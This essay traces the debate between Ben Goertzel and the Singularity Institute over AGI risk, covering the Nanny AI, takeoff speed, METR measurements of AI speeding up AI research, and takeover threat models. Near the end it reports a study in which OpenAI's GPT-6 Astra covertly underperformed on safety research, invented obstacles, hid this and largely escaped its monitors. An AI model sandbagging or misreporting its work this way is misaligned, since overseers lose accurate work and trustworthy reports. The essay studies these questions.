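- Do nothing that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.
- Hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

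He admitted that the 200 years were arbitrary and that a large part of him rebelled against the idea. He compared the Nanny to government, which he also found offensive but necessary. In his 2012 article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he even considered a version that would hold off the singularity forever.

Goertzel answered the objection that the Nanny might become a dictator by arguing, much as Vassar had in 2009, that it would have no reason to change its goals. He added that power corrupts humans because of their psychology. He had no complete answer to the worry that the Nanny might misunderstand its goals. It would have orders to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood them, but he conceded that it might misunderstand those orders too.

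According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel could fairly answer that the Nanny would not have to keep its goals through radical self-improvement, because it would barely modify itself. But its builders would still have to give it goals that people could live with for 200 years. In the essay, he had argued against provable safety on the grounds that such goals are hard to specify.

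### The cost of waiting

Goertzel's other argument against waiting for a proof was that AGI might save some of the people who die every day. He reversed the Holocaust accusation, saying that anyone who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma".

The strength of this argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. A little under one per cent of the world's population dies each year. Even if AGI would save all of them, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by about one percentage point, counting only people already alive. A delay of many decades would need a much larger reduction, and Goertzel thought the institute's theoretical problems were probably unsolvable, in which case the delay would never end. But he had said he could not estimate how likely a takeoff was or how it would turn out,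 so he could not show that the lives saved outweighed the risk.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt thought that friendliness probably could not be guaranteed, but that developers could improve the odds of it without either holding back AGI or developing it recklessly.

### His views before and after the essay

Goertzel held similar views before he became director of research in 2007 and kept them while he held the title. In 2006 he wrote a paper on the limits that the complexity of the world seemed to place on "AI friendliness", and he debated related questions with Yudkowsky at a workshop that year. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, written in August 2008, Goertzel (2008) discussed "goal drift", in which an AGI that rewrites its own code accidentally ends up with different goals. He said that he had certainly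 not solved the problem. His talk at the 2009 Summit was about reaching beneficial AGI through "Virtual Pets, Robot Children, Artificial Bioscientists, and Beyond" (The New Atlantis, 2009), much the same route as in the essay.

Goertzel was still defending that route fifteen years later. After Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, he replied in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that they had again jumped from a possible catastrophe to a nearly certain one. This time he did use the objection about random minds, writing that people would be raising "mind children" with some version of human values from the start. He also accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. That overstates the book's central claim, which is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques.

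He had also become more confident that intelligence and good values go together. He pointed out that mammals are both cleverer and more compassionate than reptiles, and that training can influence how large language models behave. The second example does not help him much, because if developers can train good values into a model, they can presumably train in bad ones. When Shapira pressed him on this in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 podcast debate, Goertzel said he had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence with nasty values would become compassionate. An AGI's starting values therefore matter a great deal on his view too. Unlike the institute, he thinks good values are not especially hard to instil, given the right architecture and upbringing.

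In 2010 Goertzel could not estimate the odds of a takeoff, but in the later debate he expected human-level AGI in about 2029 and a massive increase in capability within another six to twelve months. He thought this increase could come even faster, though a sensible AGI would be cautious about altering itself.

Goertzel has made some progress on goal drift, mainly for systems that do not yet exist. Goertzel (2020) concluded that an extremely powerful AGI might keep the spirit of its goals through repeated self-modification, but that there was no known reason to expect this of early AGIs with human-like goals. By 2024 he was not sure that perfect stability was desirable. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposed combining the pursuit of stable goals with controlled change, depending on the situation. In the debate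 he said his mathematics now covered beneficial systems above a certain level of capability, which could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He still could not prove the same for an AGI barely at human level.

That gap is awkward because he told Shapira that the greatest danger would come between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people and governments would try to use AGIs against each other. He said he had wanted to settle the matter through theory, but had reluctantly concluded that experiments would be needed too. His team's current agent, OmegaCLAW, can rewrite its own code. It has sometimes disabled itself this way, so it now tests changes on a copy first. This applies his 2010 method to a system that he says is not intelligent enough to be dangerous by itself.

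Goertzel has lost faith in the last step of the 2010 programme, in which humanity decides together how to proceed. He now calls a democratic world government that would set the pace of AGI for the common good "a pleasant idea" for science fiction. He wants many groups to develop AGI openly on a decentralised network. This is hard to reconcile with a Nanny that controls the world's surveillance and robots. He declined to estimate the probability of doom, joking that it was "π percent". Asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research, he said yes, partly because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway".

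## Where the two sides part, and the evidence since 2010

Goertzel's essay reached LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009, within a day. Supporters and critics of the institute argued over it in a long thread, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), and in 2012 Muehlhauser debated the same questions with Goertzel in writing. AI development since then has provided some evidence, though no system has yet gone through the takeoff they debated.

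### Had the institute made its argument?

Goertzel had asked for a link to a clear argument for the Scary Idea. One LessWrong reader found the request odd, because Goertzel's own reconstruction matched what the site had been saying. Another suggested Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, but admitted that the argument was too large for one paper. A critic answered that the chapter was 44 pages long, had no index and contained little like what Goertzel wanted. By October 31, only two days after Goertzel's essay appeared, a commenter had concluded from the poor response that no such document existed.

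In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel asked the institute to do one of three things: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, replied that the idea was "a commonly held view" there, but agreed that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He planned to try to formalise the idea and then write up whatever he still believed.

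Goertzel also complained that the institute's people made the claim confidently and then backed away from it. He recalled that Anna Salamon, in a guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University in 2010, told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he questioned this, she said only that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had had much the same argument with Yudkowsky and Vassar years earlier, and with Emerson before that. Muehlhauser sympathised, provided Goertzel remembered these conversations correctly.

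A simple calculation shows how far apart the two claims are. Leaving aside disasters that don't involve a hard takeoff,

P(disaster) = P(hard takeoff) × P(bad outcome | hard takeoff)

In an invented example, one person gives a hard takeoff a 0.9 chance of happening and a 0.9 chance of ending badly if it does, so the chance of disaster is 0.81. A second person puts those chances at 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 0.15. Neither of the second person's estimates is especially optimistic, yet the result is less than a fifth of the first.

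If the probability of disaster is 0.15, Goertzel is right that the Scary Idea is false, because disaster is not "highly likely". But he could still be wrong to go ahead, and the institute's policy of not building without a proof could be right. Weighed against yearly deaths of about 0.75 per cent of the population, and counting only people alive today, a delay that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile for up to about twenty years, and one that halved it for up to about ten. Counting future generations would extend both limits enormously.

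But the figure of 0.15 doesn't by itself justify waiting for a proof, since less demanding precautions might remove most of the risk. One commenter argued that such precautions wouldn't be enough, because the target was so small that anything less than a proof left almost no chance of a good outcome. This amounts to setting the second probability close to 1, which Goertzel disputed.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Goertzel said that both sides relied much more on intuition than on reason. In his view, the institute could support only the claim that a superhuman AGI "might plausibly kill everyone", and he could support only the claim that OpenCog might plausibly turn out benevolent. He thought this gave him the practical advantage, because a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of public hysteria.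 He may be right about the politics, but a rough intuition should not be enough to justify a project that could kill people who never agreed to it, just as governments usually expect the makers of a new medicine to show that it is safe.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book have since set out the case at length, so Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written it down no longer holds. Neither book could measure the two probabilities, because there are no past takeoffs to count.

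### How fast would a takeoff be?

In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared a hard takeoff to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement an AI makes to itself would lead, on average, to *k* further improvements. The process would die out after about 1,700 improvements if *k* were 0.9994, but would keep growing until something else stopped it if *k* were 1.0006. The two would look almost the same at first, so slow progress up to some point doesn't guarantee slow progress afterwards.

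A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread thought the danger lay in "closing the loop", which means letting an AI run the improved versions of itself that it designs, and perhaps control the factories that make its hardware. If the loop stays open, the AI gives the code to researchers, who decide whether to run it. The commenter doubted that a runaway was possible until an AI was much smarter than the smartest human.

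Progress since 2010 has mostly gone as Goertzel expected. AI has improved through a long series of public models from companies with large staffs and enormous computing budgets. Nobody has made a sudden leap with a seed AI written by a handful of people, which was the institute's plan in 2004. This is good evidence against a takeoff from a modest starting point, but weaker evidence about a takeoff from human-level AI, which Goertzel also thought possible.

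The steps have also been coming faster. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate, a doubling every seven months, or slightly more than a tripling each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

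Most of these tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers. Models did worse when the work called for judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures but warned that it might not extend to work that is hard to check. Choices about what to research next are hard to check, so this weakness could slow a takeoff.

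The most direct evidence about a takeoff is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As Lorica reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

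The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

Even so, AI is now speeding up the development of AI, the feedback that a hard takeoff requires. This feedback runs away only if each speed-up leads to another at least as large. Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the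 analysis of bottlenecks.

People are still part of the loop in which AI improves AI. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, which implies that people still led it in late 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

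One doubling of speed isn't enough to predict how large the next increase will be, and nobody has measured Yudkowsky's *k*. But a hard takeoff looks more likely than it did in 2010, when there was no such feedback to observe. Goertzel's forecast of a massive increase within a year of human-level AGI is now close to what the institute had in mind.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

Goertzel had taken the fragility of value to mean that an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread replied that the main problem was building such values into a machine in the first place. Most programmers, the commenter argued, would underestimate how hard this is and settle for makeshift solutions. If this is right, Goertzel's observation that human values have survived centuries of change does not address the main problem, and his observation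 that values are too vague to define precisely supports the institute's case.

Another commenter doubted that friendliness was complicated at all, arguing that ethics might rest on a few simple laws, just as the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape, comes from one short formula. The commenter thought a very intelligent AGI would cooperate with humans because it would benefit from doing so in the long run.

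The discussion then turned to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone weaker, since nobody can do everything at once. Other commenters pointed out that this assumes the stronger party can't turn the weaker one into something more useful. An AGI with that ability might gain more by rebuilding human bodies and cities into better machines than by trading with people. Their reply is convincing, and it means people could not rely on being useful to an AGI that didn't care about them.

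Goertzel put his faith in education. He told Muehlhauser that a finished OpenCog would be like a childlike "idiot savant" that people would have to teach about the world and humanity. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel rejected this as a guide to what would happen in practice. In his own "Interdependency Thesis", he proposed that intelligence and goals are closely related in the real world, so he thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to want to tile the cosmos with Mickey Mouse, though he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Muehlhauser thought a superhuman AGI would almost certainly pursue something other than what humans want, because what humans want is so complex.

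This argument mixes two questions, whether an AI knows what people value and whether it acts on that knowledge. Evidence from current language models largely supports Goertzel on the first question. Nobody wrote them a definition of harm or kindness. They learned how people use such words by training on human writing, and they learned it well enough to discuss difficult moral cases. This resembles the learning from experience he had recommended, although reading is very different from the upbringing he had in mind.

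The evidence on the second question is less reassuring. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 per cent under the other, and it didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

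OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. The company accepted that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. So the model had some grasp of ethics, but it wrongly acted on its doubts without telling anyone. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but the company couldn't find the exact cause.

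The difference between the two models is the worrying part for Goertzel's plan, because researchers who had tested only the earlier one would have had no warning about the later one. But a gap of six percentage points on certain coding tasks is not evidence that an AGI with learned values would wipe out humanity, and a person might share the doubts. The experiment also cannot show how a far more capable system would act if it no longer needed people's approval.

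### Proof, experiment or a halt

OpenAI found this problem by studying a working model, which is how Goertzel had said researchers would learn about AGI ethics. Some commenters in 2010 had also wanted more testing. One was astonished that anyone would rely on proving a program correct without running it, and asked whether the institute's people were really programmers. Another replied that testing separate components might be safe, but that running the whole program could set off a takeoff. A third thought a complete proof was not feasible because a proof about something so complex would be as likely to contain errors as the program.

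Another objection was that the institute had ignored how long a proof would take. A commenter described the risk as U-shaped, because too little rigour "ensures disaster" but too much lets a less careful group finish first. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two racing groups, in which the careless group's AGI has a 0.6 chance of causing a disaster.

| Safety work by the careful group | Chance it finishes first | Risk from its own AGI | Overall risk |
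|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Enough for a proof | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

In the last row, the careful group's AGI is very safe, but the careless group usually wins, so the overall risk is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.49. With other numbers, the lowest risk would be in a different row. The institute's 2004 policy was open to this objection.

In 2020 the institute, now called MIRI, acknowledged that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Despite its earlier doubts about enforcing a treaty, MIRI hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which would remove the race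 if it stopped every group.

Goertzel was therefore right, so far, that a proof was out of reach. MIRI came to the opposite conclusion from his, that nobody should build the machine. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that engineers grow modern AIs through training and don't know what goals the AIs end up with. They answered Goertzel's experiments by arguing that people can only test an AI safely while it is too weak to overpower them, so the first real test of a superintelligence will come when a failure can no longer be corrected.

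This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on experiments, but results from weaker systems may still be useful. Their value depends on how fast capabilities rise, as Goertzel's plan always did. If capabilities rise tenfold or more in a few months, researchers may learn little from the last tests about the system that matters, and they can't determine from today's experiments whether that will happen. A halt would also lead to deaths, as Goertzel pointed out in 2010.

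Goertzel was more worried about malicious people using early AGI than about AGI itself. One commenter thought this was part of the Scary Idea, because someone would always be reckless enough to go ahead. Another disagreed and drew an analogy with nuclear weapons. Society can try to control who has them if the fear is that someone will use them to destroy civilisation, but if any nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, nobody can be allowed to start one.

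Reports from late 2026 support Goertzel's worry, though on a much smaller scale than he feared. CyberScoop (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access, many of them probably involving AI, in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

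These attacks are also awkward for Goertzel, because he wants many groups to develop AGI openly and some of the attackers used cheap open models. The attacks don't show that misuse is a greater danger than a takeoff. Misuse produces many small incidents that people can count and learn from, while a disastrous takeoff might come without any smaller incidents first.
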